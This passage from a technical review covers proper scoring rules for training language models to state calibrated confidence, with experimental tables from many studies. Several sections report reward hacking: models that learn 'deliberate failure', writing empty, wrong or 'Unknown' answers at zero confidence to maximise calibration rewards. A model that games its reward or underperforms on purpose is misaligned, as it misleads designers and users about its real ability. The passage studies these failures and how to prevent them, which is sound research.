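A designer can also derive a proper score from the decision to answer or abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a threshold t and giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t.

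With t = 0.75, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3, and abstaining scores 0. If a model estimates a 0.8 probability that its answer is correct, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 0.7, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain. Giving 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, with a correct answer still scoring 1, creates the same incentive.

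In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the scoring rule with each question. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 3 and 9 points respectively, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

A single threshold can show only whether the model's belief that its answer is correct is above or below it. To cover the whole range, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried drawing a random threshold for each training question and putting it in the prompt. This failed because the model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

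The model then states a confidence c, and a program submits the answer if c is at least a threshold t and abstains otherwise. The reward is the average score over all thresholds. Suppose a model with a belief of 0.7 states 0.9. At thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, the program submits an answer it should have withheld. If the model states 0.5, the program withholds an answer it should have submitted at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. Only a report of 0.7 leads to the right decision at every threshold, so the average is a strictly proper score.

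To keep the rewards within bounds, Wu and colleagues rescaled them to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the break-even point at t. With every threshold weighted equally, the thresholds above c contribute c − c² to the average, whatever the outcome. Those below c contribute c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. The totals are

- right answer: 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²
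- wrong answer: −c²

This is the Brier score plus 1 for a right answer, the same reward that Damani and colleagues used.

Tan and colleagues averaged the original rewards without rescaling and got a different proper score, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A score's weight k(c) measures how heavily the score counts decisions made at threshold c. For this score, k(c) is 1/(1 − c), which increases with confidence, while the Brier score's weight is constant. If software will send every answer below 90% confidence to a person, the designer has reason to choose a score with more weight around 0.9. The logarithmic score puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, and Wu and colleagues derive a capped version of it by weighting thresholds in that way.

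A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics problems with the equal-weight score had a smoothed ECE of 0.032 on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 0.223 for the same model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Its accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 70.5%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, smoothed ECE fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46, but the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly and its stated confidence was still far too high.

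### Training with a logarithmic and a Brier score

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA and asked it for a confidence from 0 to 10. The model wrote its answer first, and the training updated only the confidence. To avoid infinite penalties, the researchers clipped the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999, which made the worst score ln 0.001, or about −6.9. They then rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to 1. This fixed rescaling doesn't change which confidence earns the highest expected reward.

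When a model can report only eleven confidence values, the best rounding depends on the score. Under the Brier score, the model should report 10 instead of 9 once its belief passes 95%, the midpoint. Under the clipped logarithmic score, it should report 10 only once its belief reaches 97.8%, because a wrong answer loses 4.6 more points at 10 than at 9.

After training, discrimination on TriviaQA rose from an AUROC of 0.586 to 0.859, and accuracy stayed at 63%. For comparison, a separate classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity was about as well calibrated (ECE 0.019) but discriminated slightly less well (AUROC 0.817).

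Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied the Brier score without reinforcement learning. Their method is supervised, which means that it adjusts the model directly to reduce a loss calculated from labeled examples. The label here is whether the model's answer was right. At the point where the model is about to state its confidence, the program reads the probability q that it gives to each whole number i from 0 to 100. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

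Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

This loss is the average Brier penalty the model would receive if it stated its confidence many times. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Decision Models* that, whenever the labels are known, using a proper score directly as a loss has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids sampling noise.

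| Work | Model | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.346 | 0.023 |
| | | MedQA (medicine) | 0.448 | 0.115 |
| | | CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.480 | 0.041 |
| | Ministral 8B | HotpotQA | 0.677 | 0.103 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.631 | 0.421 |

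Both scores can greatly improve calibration on the kind of question used in training, but the gains are uneven. On CommonsenseQA, calibration did not improve, although AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639. With the same loss and training dataset, ConfTuner reduced the calibration error of the Llama model by more than 90% but that of the Qwen model by only a third. One possible reason is that the update to each number is still proportional to the probability the model already gives it, as in reinforcement learning. Removing the sampling noise therefore does not help a model that gives low numbers almost no probability.

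### What a proper score does not secure

A proper score rewards discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right and it can't tell which, honestly reporting 50% confidence in each gives an average Brier score of −0.25. If it could sort its answers into a group that is 80% right and a group that is 20% right, honest reporting would raise the average to −0.16. But the score can't give the model the information it needs to sort them.

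A proper score also doesn't ensure that a model learns to report its confidence honestly. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on coding tasks, models trained with explicit calibration rewards still mostly reported the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers alike. The paper argues that a different reward cannot solve this because the problem comes from sampling the confidence as text.

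Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the narrow range of confidence levels that models state before training, so they propose a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each one a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, its right responses get a target of 65% and its wrong ones 15%. The targets still average 30%, which matches the model's success rate on that question. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that it practices stating low confidence as well as high. Across 16 sets of test questions, adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination for five different reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

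A score for confidence alone also does not reward correct answers. If an answer has probability p of being correct, an honest report receives an expected Brier score of −p(1 − p), which is zero whether the answer is certainly wrong or certainly right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the answers fixed, but a model that is learning to answer while it learns to report confidence also needs a reward for correct answers.

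### Errors in the answer key

If the program that checks answers makes mistakes, a proper score rewards the model for reporting the probability that its answer will be marked right, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right. Suppose the program marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right. An answer with a 95% chance of being right then has a 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% chance of being marked right. A model that assigns the answer a 95% chance of being right gets the highest expected score by reporting 86%, under the Brier score, the logarithmic score or any other strictly proper score.

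| Belief | Best report if the key gets 10% of both kinds wrong | If it accepts 20% of wrong answers | If it rejects 20% of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 95% | 86% | 96% | 76% |

If the answer key mislabels right and wrong answers at the same rate, the model learns to report confidence closer to 50%. A key that accepts wrong answers makes the model overconfident, especially on questions it usually gets wrong. Rejecting right answers makes it underconfident, especially on questions it usually gets right.

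Real graders accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. On TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted an answer as right if its word overlap with an accepted answer exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. "George H. W. Bush" scores 0.86 against "George W. Bush", so the grader would accept the wrong president. "Tisza, a river in Hungary" scores at most 0.4 against "Tisza", so the grader would reject a right answer unless the answer key listed a longer version. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders also make mistakes, sometimes accepting long but incorrect answers even in mathematics.

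A calibration test that uses the same answer key will not reveal the distortion. If the key mislabels 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a model that reports 86% confidence in answers that are right 95% of the time will look perfectly calibrated, while a model that correctly reports 95% will look overconfident by nine points. The designer needs a sample of answers that people have checked carefully, both to test the model and to estimate how often the key mislabels right answers and how often it mislabels wrong ones.

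If the answer key's error rates are known and are the same for all questions, the designer can correct the Brier score. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the key accepts and b the share of right answers that it rejects. Replacing each recorded outcome z, which is 1 or 0, with (z − a)/(1 − a − b) makes the average target equal to the true probability of being right. With 10% errors of both kinds, the targets become 1.125 and −0.125, and a model that is 95% sure again scores best by reporting 95%. If the error rates are higher on hard questions than on easy ones, a single correction will leave the confidence too low on some questions and too high on others.

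## Combine the confidence score with a reward for correct answers

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model can influence the outcome it predicts, because it chooses the answer and then reports how likely that answer is to be correct. If asked for the longest tributary of the Danube, a model could reply "the Nile, 0% sure". Because the answer is wrong and the model gave it no chance of being right, the Brier score is 0, the best possible. An honest answer of "the Tisza, 60% sure" has an expected score of only −0.24. *Deliberate failure* means giving a wrong answer with near-zero confidence because doing so earns a higher reward than an honest attempt.

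A right answer at 100% confidence also scores 0, but the model can reliably give one only on questions it has mastered, whereas it can deliberately answer any question wrong. On questions it hasn't mastered, an honest attempt has an expected score below 0.

Models learn to exploit this loophole during training. Damani and colleagues took a model that already answered 63.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly and continued its training with the Brier score alone. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence, which left both its accuracy and its calibration error (ECE) at zero. Tan and colleagues saw the same collapse when they trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open-weight model, on four datasets with either the Brier or the logarithmic score and no reward for correctness. Its accuracy was at most 0.03% at every level of difficulty.

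### Why one point for a right answer is enough

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is the Brier score plus one point for a right answer, so a right answer at confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

E(c) = p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (p − c)²

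Both halves of their theorem follow from the last form. The penalty (p − c)² is zero only when c = p, so honest reporting is best whatever the answer. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If the model gives the Tisza a 60% chance and the Sava 30%, the expected rewards for reporting them honestly are 0.36 and 0.09, and the reward for "the Nile, 0%" is 0.

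The result depends on the size of the confidence penalty. If the squared gap counts double, an honest report earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1) on average. At p = 0.3 this is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by failing. The two strategies earn the same at p = 0.5. If the reward is instead the logarithmic score plus one point for a right answer, they earn the same at about p = 0.65.

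| Chance of being right | One point plus Brier score | One point plus doubled Brier score | One point plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan and colleagues point out that a model could also fail part of the time, by answering properly in some samples and writing gibberish in others. But the expected reward is a convex function of p, the chance of success, so on each question this mix never earns a higher expected reward than the better of two policies, a full attempt every time or complete failure every time.

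### The general condition

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards leave no incentive to fail on purpose. As before, f(c) is the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Their condition has three parts:

1. The slopes have the form f′(c) = (1 − c)k(c) and g′(c) = −c k(c) for some weight k(c), as a proper score requires.
2. The weight k(c) is never negative. Stating more confidence then never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises the reward for a wrong one.
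3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one: f(0) ≥ g(0).

The requirement at zero confidence is what rules out deliberate failure. An honest report earns an expected p f(p) + (1 − p)g(p). The slope of this expression is

f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p)]

and the slopes in part 1 make the bracket zero. A small improvement in the chance of being right is therefore worth f(p) − g(p), the difference between what a right and a wrong answer earn at the honest confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, this difference is smallest at zero. If it isn't negative there, trying harder never lowers the expected reward.

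RLCR only just meets this requirement, because f(0) and g(0) are both 0. With the doubled Brier score, f(0) is −1, so a right answer given with near-zero confidence earns less than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. With the logarithmic score, f(0) is minus infinity, and no finite bonus for correctness can offset that.

A designer can still use the logarithmic score by limiting the range of confidence and giving the score less weight. Tan and colleagues converted whole-number reports from 0 to 100 into probabilities between 1/202 and 201/202. Multiplying the logarithmic score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, then removes the incentive to fail. If the lowest allowed confidence is 0.001, as in the clipped score of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, the weight can be at most 1/ln 999, or about 0.14.

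Because RLCR only just meets the requirement, it gives little incentive to improve on very hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under right-or-wrong grading. Raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.19. If the designer halves the weight of the Brier score, the expected reward becomes (p + p²)/2, and going from 0 to 10% adds 0.055. The model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual belief, but the penalty for misreporting it is half as large.

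Some designers may want the model to write "Unknown", with 0% confidence, when its chances are poor. If the Brier score has weight w, an honest attempt earns more on average than this answer only when p is above 1 − 1/w. The doubled score therefore sets a threshold of 50%, and a weight of 4 sets it at 75%. However, training may also lead the model to write "Unknown" on questions the designer wanted it to attempt.

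### When models learn to fail on purpose

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Qwen 2.5 3B. They used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and a modified version of HotpotQA in which easy questions come with both relevant paragraphs, medium questions with one and hard questions with neither. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training with each reward, counting "Unknown" as wrong.

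| Dataset and difficulty | Right-or-wrong | One point plus Brier | One point plus doubled Brier | One point plus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
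| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| HotpotQA (all hard) | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 |

Accuracy stayed close to the right-or-wrong baseline under the RLCR reward, which gives the model no incentive to fail. On modified HotpotQA, the doubled Brier score cut accuracy from the baseline by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The logarithmic score, which has a higher break-even point, lowered accuracy more at every difficulty level. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

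The hard BigMath problems seem to be an exception, because the model kept trying them although it solved only about a third, well below both break-even points. It also gave up on easy DeepMath problems under the doubled Brier score, although it could solve 53% of them. Both results would make sense if the model couldn't predict which mathematics problems were hard for it. Its estimated chance of solving each problem would then be close to its average accuracy, which is about 68% on BigMath, above both break-even points, and about 45% on DeepMath, below both. On modified HotpotQA, a missing paragraph is easy to detect, so the model could give up selectively. On the original HotpotQA, average accuracy was just above the break-even point for the logarithmic score, and accuracy barely fell. This explanation fits all four datasets, but Tan and colleagues do not test it.

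The number of questions a model abandons may therefore depend on how well it discriminates. Tan and colleagues warn that a model might deliberately fail some questions even while its average accuracy rises during training. A designer should therefore compare the model's accuracy at each level of difficulty with that of a baseline trained with a right-or-wrong reward.

A model also has to try giving up before training can reinforce it, so a reward that favors giving up can ruin one training run and have no visible effect on another. Damani and colleagues built a game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next draw. The prompt told the model that it could answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. When the reward was one point for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score, the model gave that answer almost every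 time, and its accuracy was 0. With the Brier score instead, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On their HotpotQA questions, where the prompt didn't offer the −1 option, the model trained with the logarithmic version did not collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy.

Removing the incentive does not guarantee good accuracy either. Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 3B with the Brier-log hybrid, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It meets all three parts of their condition, but accuracy on DeepMath was only 33% on easy problems, 23% on medium ones and 29% on hard ones. One possible reason is that this score gives little reward for uncertain attempts. At p = 0.4, the expected reward for an honest report is 0.09, compared with 0.16 under RLCR.

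### How well RLCR works

A model trained with RLCR writes its reasoning and its answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong with them, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after right-or-wrong training. The table compares the two methods on other questions and models, with the result for right-or-wrong training first in each pair.

| Model and training data | Test questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
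|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9, 56.2 | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Big-Math | Three mathematics datasets | 72.9, 72.7 | 0.26, 0.10 | 0.47, 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Big-Math | Five other datasets | 52.5, 50.9 | 0.49, 0.25 | 0.52, 0.60 |
| OLMo 2 7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.7, 61.3 | 0.38, 0.09 | 0.51, 0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 62.7, 61.8 | 0.36, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.58 |

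RLCR improved calibration and discrimination in every row, but its average error of more than 20 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. Damani and colleagues also compared it with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that they trained to predict whether the right-or-wrong model's answers were correct. The classifier nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07. On the six other datasets, its ECE was 0.24 and its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.68 for RLCR.

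Most of the gain in calibration comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model could also give incompatible answers to the same question across samples, with confidences that added up to more than 100%. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, address this by training a model to list several answers at once, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers on the list minus the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, so it does not require the best answer to come first. On a medical dataset, the lists contained more right answers than separate samples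 from an RLCR model, but the accuracy of the first answer fell from 55% to 43%.

### Why proper scores can leave opposite biases

As the previous section described, scores lenient toward overconfidence tend to leave models more overconfident when training stops before the optimum. Tan and colleagues arranged a family of rewards from most lenient to strictest. All of them meet the condition for avoiding deliberate failure, but right-or-wrong grading, the most lenient, barely meets it because it ignores confidence. Their formulas imply the following losses in expected reward for a model with a belief of 0.7.

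| Reward, from lenient to strict on overconfidence | Loss from stating 0.5 | Loss from stating 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

The Brier-log hybrid puts most of its weight on decisions at high confidence, so it penalizes a model more for reporting confidence above its belief than for reporting confidence below it by the same amount. The Overconfidence rewards put more weight at low confidence, so they penalize underreporting more. A reward with a larger number in its name is closer to its end of the range.

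This imbalance can affect a trained model in two ways. Most models start out overconfident, and if the reward penalizes overconfidence only lightly, training corrects it slowly and some of it remains when training stops. Sampling also makes the stated confidence vary, which can shift the best target. If the stated confidence randomly lands 10 points above or below its target, the best target for a belief of 70% is 67% under the hybrid, because the hybrid penalizes overshooting so heavily. The best target is 71% under Overconfidence-4 and exactly 70% under RLCR.

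When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on BigMath, Overconfidence-1000 left it only slightly less overconfident than right-or-wrong training did, while RLCR and the hybrid left it well calibrated. A designer who knows overconfidence is more harmful than underconfidence could choose a stricter reward as a precaution, but this can result in poor accuracy, as it did with the hybrid on DeepMath.

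### One reward or separate rewards

RLCR gives each response a single reward, which applies to the reasoning, the answer and the confidence together. A poorly chosen confidence can therefore count against good reasoning. Suppose the model samples four right answers to a question, three at 90% confidence and one at 10%. Their rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.19, averaging 0.79. The last response is 0.60 below average, so the update makes all of it less likely, including the correct reasoning. Under right-or-wrong grading, all four would get the same reward, so the update would not make that reasoning less likely.

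Estimates of the resulting loss of accuracy vary widely. Damani and colleagues found a loss of less than one percentage point on the kind of question they used in training. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models with each reward on mathematics problems. Accuracy with RLCR was 0.6 points lower for Qwen3 8B, 2.0 points lower for Qwen2.5 7B and 7.4 points lower for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

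Lee and Lee keep the single reward but have the model report a second number, its confidence r in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward falls as the squared gap between r and the answer confidence c grows. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls as r² grows. Compared with RLCR, this recovered 1.7 of the 2.0 points of accuracy that Qwen2.5 7B had lost and 4.6 of the 7.4 that the Llama model had lost. On six datasets of other kinds, ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3 8B.

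With the extra terms, the combined reward is no longer proper. If both terms have weight λ, the best report is p/[1 + λp(1 − p)], which is below the model's actual belief p. With λ = 0.5, a model that is 70% sure maximizes its expected reward by stating 63%. The best expected reward still rises with p, so the model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. But part of the improvement may come from lower stated confidence, which helps any model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions. The results for Qwen2.5 7B are consistent with this, since its AUROC on the six datasets was 0.54 with either method. Qwen3 8B's AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69, so lower stated confidence cannot be the whole explanation.

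*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* separates the rewards instead. The model reasons and answers first, then states its confidence. The correctness reward applies only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward applies only to the stated confidence. With Qwen3 8B, this method matched the accuracy of right-or-wrong training across five mathematics benchmarks and exceeded RLCR's by 4.3%.

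The paper argues that a shared reward loses accuracy because its two aims conflict. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones, so making right answers more common also raises average confidence, which should fall if the model is overconfident. But the proof treats the model's accuracy as fixed while its confidence changes. For example, suppose a model is right half the time and states 95% confidence when right and 90% when wrong. If training raises its accuracy to 60% by making the right answers more common, average confidence rises from 92.5% to 93%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 42.5 points to 33. Better accuracy and better calibration therefore need not conflict. A more convincing explanation for the lost accuracy is that the shared reward penalizes good reasoning when the stated confidence is badly chosen.

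Rewarding the answer and the confidence score separately removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, however large the confidence penalty, because the text that produces a wrong answer no longer receives any reward. The designer can then use the Brier or logarithmic score at any weight without checking the reward for a correct answer at zero confidence.

The drawback is that training no longer rewards reasoning for revealing which answers are likely to be right. In the previous section's example, a model that was right half the time learned to sort its answers into a group that was 80% right and a group that was 20% right. Under RLCR, this would raise its average reward from 0.25 to 0.34, but a reward for correctness alone would stay the same because the model's accuracy did not change.

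Damani and colleagues tested a version of this separation. They started with the model from right-or-wrong training and applied the Brier score only to the analysis and the confidence. On HotpotQA, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. On the other datasets, AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. Separation may not be the only cause of the difference, since this model learned to report confidence only after it had learned to answer. Damani and colleagues suggest that the earlier training may have made it a poor starting point.

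## Check that the training algorithm preserves the score

The previous sections compared expected rewards, but the training algorithm first converts each reward into an advantage. This conversion can remove the incentive to report truthful probabilities that a proper score provides. With the standard version of GRPO, a model rewarded with the logarithmic score can learn to report 99% for events that happen 70% of the time.

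The problem is easiest to see in forecasting, where every forecast of an event is scored against the same outcome. So in this section, p is the probability that an event happens, given what the model knows.

### Four ways to compute an advantage

Suppose the training program samples G responses to a prompt and the grader gives response i the reward rᵢ.

| Algorithm | Advantage of response i |
|---|---|
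| GRPO | (rᵢ − mean of all G rewards) / standard deviation of the G rewards |
| GRPO without the division | rᵢ − mean of all G rewards |
| RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) | rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 rewards |
| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | rᵢ − reward predicted by a second model |

Subtracting a baseline does not change which responses training favors on average. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, for a group of G responses, subtracting the group mean gives exactly the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G. With eight responses the factor is 7/8, which has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate. Only the division in the first row can change what the model learns to report.

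### How the division shifts the target

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Half the responses in a group report 65% and the other half 75%, and the reward is the Brier score.

| Outcome | Chance | Score for 65% | Score for 75% | Advantage of 75%, without division | Advantage of 75%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.1225 | −0.0625 | +0.03 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 30% | −0.4225 | −0.5625 | −0.07 | −1 |
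| Expected value | | −0.2125 | −0.2125 | 0 | +0.4 |

Reports of 65% and 75% have the same expected score because they are equally far from 70%. The 75% report gains a little over the other if the event happens and loses a lot if it doesn't, but the gain is frequent enough to balance the loss. However, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is 0.03 if the event happens and 0.07 if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so training favors 75% because the gain is more frequent.

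The same thing happens with any smooth proper score. Suppose the reports cluster around q with a small spread s. The slopes of a proper score at q are (1 − q)k(q) if the event happens and −q k(q) if it doesn't, so the standard deviations are about (1 − q)k(q)s and q k(q)s. After the division, the two outcomes have weights proportional to p/(1 − q) and (1 − p)/q instead of p and 1 − p. To first order, training therefore pulls the reports toward

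pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The odds of the target are the odds of p multiplied by the odds of q. If p is 0.7 and the reports start at the honest 0.7, the target is about 0.84. Once the reports reach 0.84, the target is 0.93, then 0.97, and so on toward 1. For any p above 0.5, the target is higher than the current reports. If p is exactly 0.5, the target equals the current reports, whatever they are, so training does not correct wrong reports.

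The weight k(q) drops out of the formula, so the choice of proper score makes no difference at this level of approximation. The division turns every proper score into something close to the absolute-error rule, under which the best report is 0 or 1.

The division also removes the size of the difference between reports. If half a group reports 70% and half 71%, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for 50% and 90%. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) omits the division from its Brier-score training because dividing can turn small differences into extreme updates.

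### What happens in training

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compared the four algorithms in two experiments, using the logarithmic score as the reward. The first used 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had a true rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The "model" was only a table of the probabilities of reporting each value from 1% to 99% in each category.

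In the second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a real laboratory screen. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. They tested it on genes left out of training.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiment | AUROC, gene experiment | Accuracy, gene experiment |
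|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial questions, the model trained with standard GRPO ended up reporting 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category with a true rate below 50%. The more likely answer was right 75.1% of the time, so 99% confidence in it was 23.9 points too high, which is the calibration error in the table. Accuracy was almost the same for all four algorithms, so a designer who monitors only accuracy would miss the problem.

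The gene experiment may overstate the harm that standard GRPO does in practice. Its validation reward started falling early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated a late checkpoint to match the other algorithms. A developer who stopped training when that reward peaked would have had a less overconfident model.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already dropped the division when they used the Brier score as the reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%, but some responses mixed English with Chinese or became gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such text and 100,000 more training questions.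 The resulting model had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 before training.

Removing the division also makes the choice of score matter again. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on news events with each of five proper scores, subtracting only the group mean. ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the logarithmic score and 0.057 with the Brier score, but only to 0.095 with a score that puts most of its weight near 50%. They ran the full comparison only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

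### Events with more than two outcomes

With two outcomes, the division pushes forecasts toward 0 or 1. With three or more, it can also flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for large groups of responses that work from the same evidence. The shifted target for each outcome is proportional to the model's belief in it divided by the standard deviation of the rewards the group would get if that outcome occurred. The target equals the belief only if these standard deviations are equal. The forecast becomes sharper if likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations.

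For example, suppose a model's beliefs about three outcomes are 45%, 30% and 25%. Half its responses report 50%, 25% and 25%, and the other half report 40%, 35% and 25%. The two reports have the same expected Brier score, summed over the three outcomes. The first scores 0.17 higher if the first outcome happens, 0.23 lower if the second does and 0.03 lower if the third does. The division makes all three differences the same size, so the first report's 55% chance of scoring lower outweighs its 45% chance of scoring higher. Training therefore moves probability away from the most likely outcome.

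Ye and colleagues fix this by subtracting the group mean and leaving out the division. They prove that this preserves the direction of the expected update for any group size. To test it, they trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model that searches news articles before making a forecast. With the logarithmic score as the reward, the average Brier loss on new events was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, compared with 0.731 for the untrained model. Training with the division therefore made the forecasts worse. It did not significantly change how often the model's top outcome was right, but mainly harmed calibration. In these runs, the forecasts became too sharp rather than too flat.

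The proof does not fully cover this kind of training, because the model can search for different evidence in each response within a group. The experiment suggests the remedy works anyway.

### When the distortion matters

The distortion depends on the responses in a group sharing one outcome and on the model being uncertain about that outcome. If p is already 0.99, the target shifts only slightly, to 0.9999.

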